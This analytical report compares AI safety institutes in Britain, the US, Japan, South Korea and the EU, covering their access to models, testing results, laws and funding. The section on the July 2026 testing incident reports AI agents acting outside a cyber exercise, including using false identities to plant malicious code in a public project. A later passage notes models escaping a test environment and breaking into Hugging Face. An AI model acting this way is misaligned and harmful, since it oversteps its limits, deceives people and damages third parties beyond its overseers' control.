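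Its best-known publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which DSIT named as a key achievement of the year. Computer Weekly reported that it draws on two years of testing. According to DIGIT, the report found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier, and that the length of some cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In July 2026 the institute released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber capability. The analysis found that the gap had shrunk that year, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

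The American centre does more work on standards. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring systems after release, and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. A draft guide on measuring "uplift" (how much an AI system adds to what a person can do) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but other bodies can. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official who led American AI diplomacy, gives the example of a NIST document on protecting sensitive information that began as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts.

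The centre also specialises in Chinese models, and by August 2026 it had published five reports on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Just Security, the British institute's published evaluations had covered only American systems until 2026. The American centre's focus on Chinese models closely matches its official mandate, which includes tracking international competition.

One such report evaluates GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre judged that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On cyber tasks, the gap was smaller, at about four months. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but it seemed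 better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or get around its rules.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In one test, an agent had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these scores overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

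The institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3's release, which makes an earlier delay look like a choice rather than a lack of skill. According to the first-hand account in the Just Security article, the American centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while the department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

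The American reports stopped soon after the Kimi K3 assessment. Congress began asking why in August, and ABC News reported in November that the centre was no longer publishing its research. The draft guide on uplift came out under the centre's newest name, so either the halt applied only to reports on particular models or some publishing had resumed by December.

### The July 2026 testing incident

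The British institute's deeper access to models also led to a serious accident. During cyber tests in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute (AISI) described the accident in its *Incident Report*. Its staff had run seven models 122 times on simulated networks. They had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access to find out how much the models could do.

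In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

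The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the activity within about an hour. The institute accepted part of the blame because it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and was slow to reconsider. It also had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran. Some of the tasks were set up wrongly, which led agents to believe they had no legitimate way to solve them, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

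Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test. The institute is building finer controls on what agents can reach and live monitoring that can block them. It is also checking past tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The finding clearly changed practice, although the practice was the institute's own. Wählisch credits the institute for publishing the episode and argues that an institute's security deserves the same scrutiny as a company's.

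### The US executive order and the White House accord

In 2026 the US government moved towards the British practice of testing models before release, but it gave most of the work to bodies other than its AI institute. The plan discussed that spring resembled Britain's, according to *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (Tom's Hardware). It would involve the National Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director (a White House office) and the Director of National Intelligence.

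An executive order in June then set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, with classified tests of advanced cyber capability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that various officials would share the review, that models would be kept in high-security environments with logs of who used them, and that the White House did not plan to publish the rules. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* points out that only the participating companies would know the details.

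The order's effect on the US centre is unclear. Officials were still deciding NIST's role in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under its mandate, the centre leads unclassified evaluations, so it does not lead the order's main tests, which are classified. It may still help with them, because it also works with defence and intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, raised the more basic question of who has the final say on whether a model is safe to release.

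The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did even less for the centre. Leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended, and to prevent those systems from hacking others. Trump then created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, who come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the federal personnel office, with none from the Commerce Department.

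On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will do the kind of checking that an AI safety institute might have done. The centre could gain some influence if they adopt NIST's guidance, but the reported terms don't require that. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies keep their commitments.

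A comparison of only the two institutes would show them drifting apart in 2026, although both governments were testing frontier models before release.

### How voluntary access works

In both countries, developers decide whether an institute can test their models. A developer typically signs an agreement and lets the institute's staff use a new model before release, sometimes with the filters off. The testers report what they find to the developer, which decides what to fix, when to release the model and how much to publish. In May 2026 the US centre reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

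Wählisch shares the earlier critics' worry that relying on goodwill discourages criticism, and adds that a company can advertise a government test of its model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was good enough.

The British and American arrangements are formally nearly the same, but the US government can also put pressure on American companies through means unrelated to its testing centre. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology for the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Anthropic got permission to restore access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The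 White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official nevertheless described companies' participation in the government's arrangements as voluntary.

Even if a developer is willing to work with a British tester, the developer's own government may object. That risk had little to do with how the British institute was set up, and more money would not have removed it.

### The September 2026 access dispute

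By late July, British testers were using Mythos 5 with its filters off, but Anthropic did not give them the successor, Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic described the newer model as available only to certain US organisations. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in early September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this gap in access. He said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

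Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

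The United States said it wanted time to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. On that account, Britain would eventually get the models, but might get them too late for its testing to be useful. If the American review ended shortly before a release, British testers would have little time to find a flaw and the developer little time to fix it.

The senior official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If that is true, American agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before Britain tested it, but nobody has said publicly whether they had. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety. British officials played down the impact and said they were working closely with Washington.

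On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The developers could again share models with the British institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the length of the interruption as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap started sooner for at least one model, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September.

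The reversal left developers free to share again, but it gave the British institute no right to receive anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

### What changed as a result of the tests

The best public evidence of outcomes is that developers fixed flaws the institutes found. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to engineering fixes.

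This is stronger evidence than a count of tests because it links a particular finding to a repair. It also counts against the idea that results follow budgets, since the much smaller American centre's work led to a fix too. But OpenAI was describing its own conduct, and its engineers might have found the same flaws later. One case also cannot show how often either institute finds something important.

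The British government makes broader claims. In March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens. The number would be more informative if the public knew how serious the flaws were, how many the developers fixed, and whether the fixes held. Keeping a flaw secret is reasonable until the developer fixes it, but harder to justify afterwards.

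Changes to releases are easier to find in the United States, but they didn't come from the centre. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then set out plans for a limited rollout. The export order against Anthropic the same month also changed who could use a model. The published accounts don't attribute either change to a test by the centre.

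Less is known about what the American reports on Chinese models have achieved. The centre cannot expect Z.ai or Moonshot to repair a model at its request, and nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The reports can help companies decide what to use and officials decide what to restrict. It is unclear whether they have done so, and the Just Security article treats most of those benefits as still to be achieved.

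### Whether an institute needs the power to compel

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute "highly effective", citing the vulnerabilities it has found, the spread of its tools and its success in hiring technical staff. Kim Myung-joo, who runs South Korea's institute, also told ZDNet Korea that Britain leads the world in evaluating AI. But tools are outputs, staff are resources, and a reputation for good testing is not evidence that the public is safer. Of the achievements listed, only finding vulnerabilities comes close to an outcome, and only if developers fixed them.

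Wählisch objects that the institute can discover a dangerous capability but cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for another test. Without a formal way to refer findings to an authority that can act on them, an institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

One reply is that developers often want to know about flaws. A weakness that lets an attacker take over a user's session is bad for business, so the company will usually fix it without a legal order. Legal powers would matter more when the fix is expensive, such as delaying a profitable model for three months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's list of achievements includes no delayed release, so the British record is not evidence that goodwill is enough in those cases.

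A British law would also have been a weak defence against the September request. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. But if the US government told an American company to wait, the company would face conflicting demands from two governments, one of which controls its exports. It might simply release the model in Britain later. A legal duty would still help in the more ordinary case of a company that was merely reluctant to submit its models.

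Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access by helping to build a British industry of AI auditors, setting requirements for testing critical systems, and leading research on how to verify what AI agents do. The institute can also test open-weight models without a developer's permission once the weights are public. These are sensible ways to stay useful during a dispute with Washington, but they would not replace a test that finds a flaw in a closed model while there is still time to fix it.

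## Japan and South Korea: similar aims, unequal capacity

Japan and South Korea are more alike than Britain and the United States. Both are Asian democracies that opened institutes in 2024, Japan in February and South Korea in November, and belong to the Network. Neither government has the influence over the leading American developers that the US government has.

Both governments also put growth first. South Korea's official AI plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, according to 이 in *화이트해커 보안제도·K-문샷까지…정부, AI 5대 핵심 정책 한꺼번에 의결*. Japan aims to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, according to its science minister, 城内 (2025), in *日本の最新の科学技術政策*. Private investment in AI was small in both countries in 2024, at $0.93 billion in Japan and $1.33 billion in South Korea, compared with $109 billion in the United States,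 according to 齊藤 (2026) in *AISIへの期待*, a Cabinet Office presentation.

### Where the match is weak

Japan has more than twice as many people as South Korea, and its institute started nine months earlier. The institute can also draw on four national research organisations through a partnership agreement. Their projects include a dataset for testing the safety of language models and a system that checks a model's answers against the web (J-AISI, 2025). Most of the researchers involved don't count as institute staff, so the institute's headcount understates what the Japanese state can do.

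South Korea is spending heavily on domestic models. Teams from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are competing in a state-backed project to build a national foundation model. The government also plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. This gives the Korean institute capable domestic models to test, and the companies building them can hardly refuse because they want public support. Japan's prime minister has also asked for a domestic general-purpose model, mainly as a basis for robots, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on strengthening Japan's institute.

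If the two institutes do different work, then, staff and money are only one possible reason. The countries also have very different AI laws.

### Two AI laws

South Korea's parliament passed its AI framework act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, AI 기본법 손본다…제도개선 연구반 출범* (2026). The act regulates the safety of very powerful models, "high-impact" AI in sectors such as energy and finance, and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also gives the safety institute a legal basis, which the British and American institutes lack.

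The safety duties apply only to models above a threshold of training computation, which ZDNet Korea's *조항 손질 나선 AI 기본법…"미래 세대 보호·신뢰 회복까지 담아야"* (2026) gives as 10²⁶ operations. The Korea Herald reported that when the act took effect, officials believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. They also knew of no domestic service that counted as high-impact. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train could release a dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

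Enforcement is light even for companies that the act covers. The government can fine a company only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which is negligible for a large developer. The government has also promised not to investigate or penalise companies during a grace period of at least a year, which runs until late January 2027 at the earliest. Officials have said they may extend it.

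The act is already under revision. In March the science ministry convened about 40 experts to review it, and members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One bill would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Officials could then cover models that the computing threshold misses. In November the national AI strategy committee adopted a common framework for future AI legislation that gives priority to the act, as 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. The act's weaknesses could therefore affect other laws too.

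Japan's AI Promotion Act, from May 2025, relies on guidance and places no enforceable safety duties on developers. The state writes guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023, and expects companies to cooperate. The government can also investigate, collect information, and give companies guidance and advice, as 城内 explained in the same presentation.

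South Korea is clearly stricter on paper, but the gap is narrower in practice because, as an expert told Schwab and colleagues, Japanese companies tend to treat ministry guidance as an order. In 2026, South Korea had also promised not to investigate anyone, despite its binding law. Japan's Cabinet Office, by contrast, wants the country's institute to give technical help with investigations under the Japanese act, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. Neither law required any developer to hand over a frontier model for testing.

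### Staff, computers and money

The most direct comparison of the two institutes comes from figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a South Korean member of parliament, obtained from the science ministry and the Korean institute. The figures also cover Britain and the United States, and 김 reported them in September 2026.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 technical evaluators | 31 |
| Planned staff | Not given | 60 in 2026, later 200 |
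| GPU servers | 5, including 2 rented | Not given |
| Budget | 8.9 billion won for 2026 | More than 80 billion won |

The table suggests that Japan has five times the staff and nine times the money, but neither ratio compares like with like.

South Korea's six evaluators test models directly. They work in a seven-person evaluation office, where the other member handles law and standards. The count of six excludes staff in the rest of the institute.

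Japan's 31, by contrast, are the whole institute. The 内閣府 paper gave the same number in April and noted that it included people who also hold posts at the institute's parent agency or at RIKEN, a national research organisation. The Korean data gave an identical number five months later, so they may have repeated an old figure. The Japanese institute's overview from July, J-AISI (2026), describes teams for strategy, evaluation and security but gives no headcount for any of them. It is therefore unclear how many of the 31 test models, and the number could be smaller than South Korea's six.

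Some of Japan's staffing targets are also firmer than others. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for the institute to have 60 people in the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The figure of 200 comes from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who asked in December 2025 for an institute as large as Britain's. The roadmap gives no date for reaching 200.

The budgets also differ in kind. South Korea's 8.9 billion won is the institute's budget for one year. Japan's figure matches the ¥8.8 billion in the government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which comes on top of regular funding. Some of that money goes to outside bodies, including a national laboratory that will study the safety of robots working alongside people. The institute received only ¥380 million from the previous year's supplementary budget, or about 3.5 billion won at the exchange rate implied by the Korean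 data. That is less than half of what South Korea's institute has now. Japan's funding advantage is therefore very new, and it will last only if the government replaces this one-off payment with regular funding.

Computing power is the hardest part to compare. Lee's office said five servers were not enough to test the largest models properly, or models running without their safeguards. The problem is likely to grow, because tests of AI agents take longer than question-and-answer tests and need many repeated runs. Japan's supplementary budget includes money for computers and a dedicated test environment, but the published plans don't say how many machines the institute has or will buy.

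### South Korea's safety budget and its delayed plan

South Korea is spending more on AI safety each year, but its spending on AI as a whole is growing much faster. The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 allots 27.4 billion won to safety and trust and 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure, a ratio of 1 to 224. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports these figures and gives the 2024 ratio as 1 to 36. Safety spending would rise by 36% in 2027 and performance and infrastructure spending by 116%, which implies a ratio of about 1 to 141 in 2026.

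The ratio of the safety budget to the performance and infrastructure budget is a poor measure of whether safety spending is adequate. Testing a model costs far less than building the data centres to run it, so there is little reason to expect the two budgets to grow in step. A single 3.85 trillion won purchase of GPU servers makes up more than 60% of the performance and infrastructure budget. Without it, the ratio would be about 1 to 84. The safety budget also covers much more than the institute, including work on deepfakes and AI ethics.

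The server purchase is more revealing than the ratio. A government that plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on GPU servers could afford to give its safety testers more than five, so the institute's shortage of computers reflects the government's priorities.

Safety also receives a very small share of AI spending in Japan. Takaichi said the government's latest economic package contained more than ¥400 billion of AI measures, at least 45 times the institute's supplementary funding. The two countries' spending categories are too different for a precise comparison.

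South Korea's government has not yet settled how its safety work fits together. In February 2026 the science ministry promised a national AI safety master plan within the first half of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *'몰트북' 개인정보 침해 위험 없나…정부, 국민 의견 듣는다* (2026). By September the deadline had moved to December, and the ministry was assembling a group of about 25 officials, company representatives and experts to work on the plan. 김 (2026) lists three draft strategies in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to the risks of advanced AI, and safer AI in daily life. There was no public sign of a finished plan by 5 December.

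### Whether an institute should stand alone

South Korea's institute is a subsidiary of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public research body. Lee argues that this makes it harder for the institute to hire specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants to amend the framework act to give the institute legal independence, with its own budget and control over hiring.

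The argument about hiring is plausible, since a research body's ordinary salaries may not be enough to attract engineers. The argument about independence is more complicated because the science ministry runs the national model project and the institute evaluates the safety of the project's models. A bad result could embarrass the ministry. Separating the institute from ETRI would not remove the pressure on it if the ministry still controlled its funding.

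Politicians in Japan want to tie the institute more closely to the rest of government. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency jointly oversee, and 12 ministries and agencies take part in its work. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has proposed that the Cabinet Office help supervise the institute and contribute to its regular funding, and that every ministry send staff. Adding the Cabinet Office as a supervisor would require a change in the law. The committee also wants the institute to be able to pay more than civil service salaries, so it agrees with Lee on hiring.

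The Japanese proposal addresses the Cabinet Office's finding that the institute could not direct the national laboratories whose research it depends on. But answering to more ministries may make it harder for the institute to set its own priorities or publish something that one of them dislikes. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. This raises a separate question about independence from business, although Sompo is not a frontier AI developer.

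### Guides in Japan, tests in South Korea

The Japanese institute is best known for its guides. Its July overview lists guides to evaluating AI systems, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality, handling AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. The institute has also set up working groups with companies on healthcare and robotics.

In its paper, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) judged that the institute lacked the staff and facilities to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had released a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, but NEC and other contractors had built it. It had also shared a safety dataset with other countries under its own name, though the National Institute of Informatics had made the dataset. The institute did not check models for backdoors or for attempts to manipulate what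 users think. Because it was short of people and money, it had produced only guides for companies.

The economy ministry (経済産業省) made a similar assessment in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Both documents set out plans to strengthen the institute, which was a reason to stress its weaknesses, but the institute's own list of publications is consistent with their assessments.

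South Korea's institute does test models. In a November interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said that in its first two years the institute had evaluated models from the national foundation model project and studied the safety of AI agents with a research institute in Singapore. It had also taken part in evaluations for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use. 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited the institute in autumn 2026 and reported that it tests recent Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, and for what agents might do on their own.

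Some of this work would be hard for a foreign institute to do. Kim pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't show that the model is safe for Korean users.

At least until spring 2026, Japan's institute, which had the larger reported staff, was doing different work from Korea's, and less of the work for which AI safety institutes are best known. Headcount can't explain this difference, but the laws may explain part of it, because Japan governs AI through guidance and needs somebody to write it. The Korean institute also had domestic models to test and a ministry that wanted them tested. But both explanations are guesses based on a single pair of countries.

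Japan's new funding should pay for some of each kind of work. The economy ministry is aiming for three datasets, one evaluation program, and one guide and one tool for the risks of advanced AI systems such as agents. The Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for the institute to build a test environment and then evaluate models, including for whether they help people make chemical or biological weapons. The government also asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials. Five would work on industry-specific guidelines, data quality and certification, and three on security. The rest would handle administration, foreign liaison and a survey of how people use AI. The institute is hiring researchers and engineers separately, and whether it becomes a serious testing body depends mostly on them.

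The Korean institute is taking on work that has little to do with frontier models. It plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. In November it and the science ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and risks, which the institute will check and pass on to the companies concerned. These reports could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but handling them could take up a lot of time at an institute with six technical evaluators. Kim already says that specialist companies will have to do some of the testing.

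### Access and results

Neither institute has nearly as much access to unreleased models as Britain's does. Kim said that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that South Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. Kim also said that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

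Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they agreed to share information about evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI is heading. The summary doesn't mention access to models before release. The ruling party committee wants developers around the world to commission the institute to test their models before launch, but a developer that already works with the British and American institutes would need a reason to add a third, perhaps expertise in Japanese.

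There is very little evidence of outcomes in either country. The Korean evaluations for Kakao and the National Assembly took place before people used the systems, when changes are easiest to make. Kim said such work gives developers a chance to find and fix weaknesses early, but didn't name any that had been fixed. A Japanese company may have avoided an accident by following one of the guides, but there would be no record of it. Nothing public in either country compares with OpenAI's account of the flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent.

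### Whether they are heading for the same destination

Haggard and McKinney, two former American diplomats, are more optimistic in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026). They write that Japan "is moving along a different track toward the same destination" as South Korea, meaning that both countries are building a national system for governing AI, with a law, detailed rules and new institutions all developing at once. They also warn against treating the two countries as a bloc, and consider any convergence more meaningful because neither government forced it on the other.

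The two institutes' plans show similar aims. Both want to test agents in realistic environments. Japan is paying for a dedicated test environment, and the Korean institute has asked its government for an isolated facility that companies could share. Both want international standards, so that other countries will accept their results. Both countries also look to Britain as a model. Takaichi wants an institute the size of Britain's, and Kim told ZDNet Korea that South Korea was trying to catch up with Britain in evaluation. This looks like learning or imitation, and suggests the two institutes could grow more alike because each is copying Britain, with little direct influence on each other.

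The claim is weaker as a description of what the institutes do now. Haggard and McKinney write that Japan's institute "now conducts frontier model evaluations", but give no example. Four months earlier, the Cabinet Office had said it could not evaluate models itself. The institute may have made quick progress with its new funding, or Haggard and McKinney may have meant the joint tests it helps lead in the Network. But its July overview, published a month before their article, lists no frontier evaluation among its main products.

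They also credit both countries' laws with addressing how governments learn about serious incidents. In November, Kim was still calling for a procedure to ensure that South Korea is told about accidents abroad that affect Korean users. This gap is important because South Koreans mostly use foreign frontier models.

The two institutes probably also have different goals. In its plan for the Japanese institute, the economy ministry says the institute's guides, tools and benchmarks are meant to increase private investment in AI. Kim's most urgent priority is a system that can respond immediately when AI harms members of the public. An institute could achieve either goal without the other.

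## The European Union: an AI Office with legal powers

The EU AI Office belongs to the same Network as the British, American, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but it is also a regulator that can fine companies. The Office should therefore be a good test of whether legal authority achieves more than voluntary cooperation, but most of its powers date only from August 2026. It also has far fewer technical staff than the British institute, so a simple comparison between the two can't isolate the effect of legal authority.

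### A regulator inside the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and is not independent of the Commission. The full Commission makes the most important decisions, including whether to fine a company. The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen, who is also responsible for making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

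Most of the Office doesn't test or regulate frontier models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, whose subjects include robotics, innovation and health. One unit handles regulation and compliance. The AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, most resembles a national institute.

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts of the unit are slightly lower. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's, gives 37 officials, and an AI researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimated about 35. AP's *EU to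 crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people, but this probably refers to the existing unit, which is about that size. On any of these counts, the unit has less than half as many people as the British institute has in technical roles alone.

The budgets are harder to compare. The €46.5 million reported in 2024 was a set-up cost, not a yearly budget. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires that the Office have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

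Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The safety unit did recruit some specialists, including one from the British institute. But it had no permanent head until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. The Office was also still looking for a lead scientific adviser then, but by August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

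### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, classed in the act as models with "systemic risk", must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold.

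These duties began on 2 August 2025. The powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with them, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission's online edition of the act sets out four powers, each in its own article. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Office may talk to the provider before sending it.

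*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July 2026, lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and any other access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch what the testers do. A voluntary agreement might include some of this, but the provider would have to agree to each item.

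The third power, under Article 93, lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the Office needs competent testers before it can use this part of the article. A provider can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

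Finally, *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Christoph also describes a lower limit of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for them as for companies that break the underlying rules.

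The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

The Office doesn't license models, so a developer can release one without its approval, and the act has few rules for models that never reach the European market. This leaves a gap around testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times described this as a murky area for enforcement because the act generally exempts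 testing before release. So the EU has stronger formal powers than Britain, but its authority over testing before release, the work for which the British institute is best known, is weaker than one might expect.

### The code of practice

The act's duties are broad, and a phrase such as "assess and mitigate systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in summer 2025, adds detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign it.

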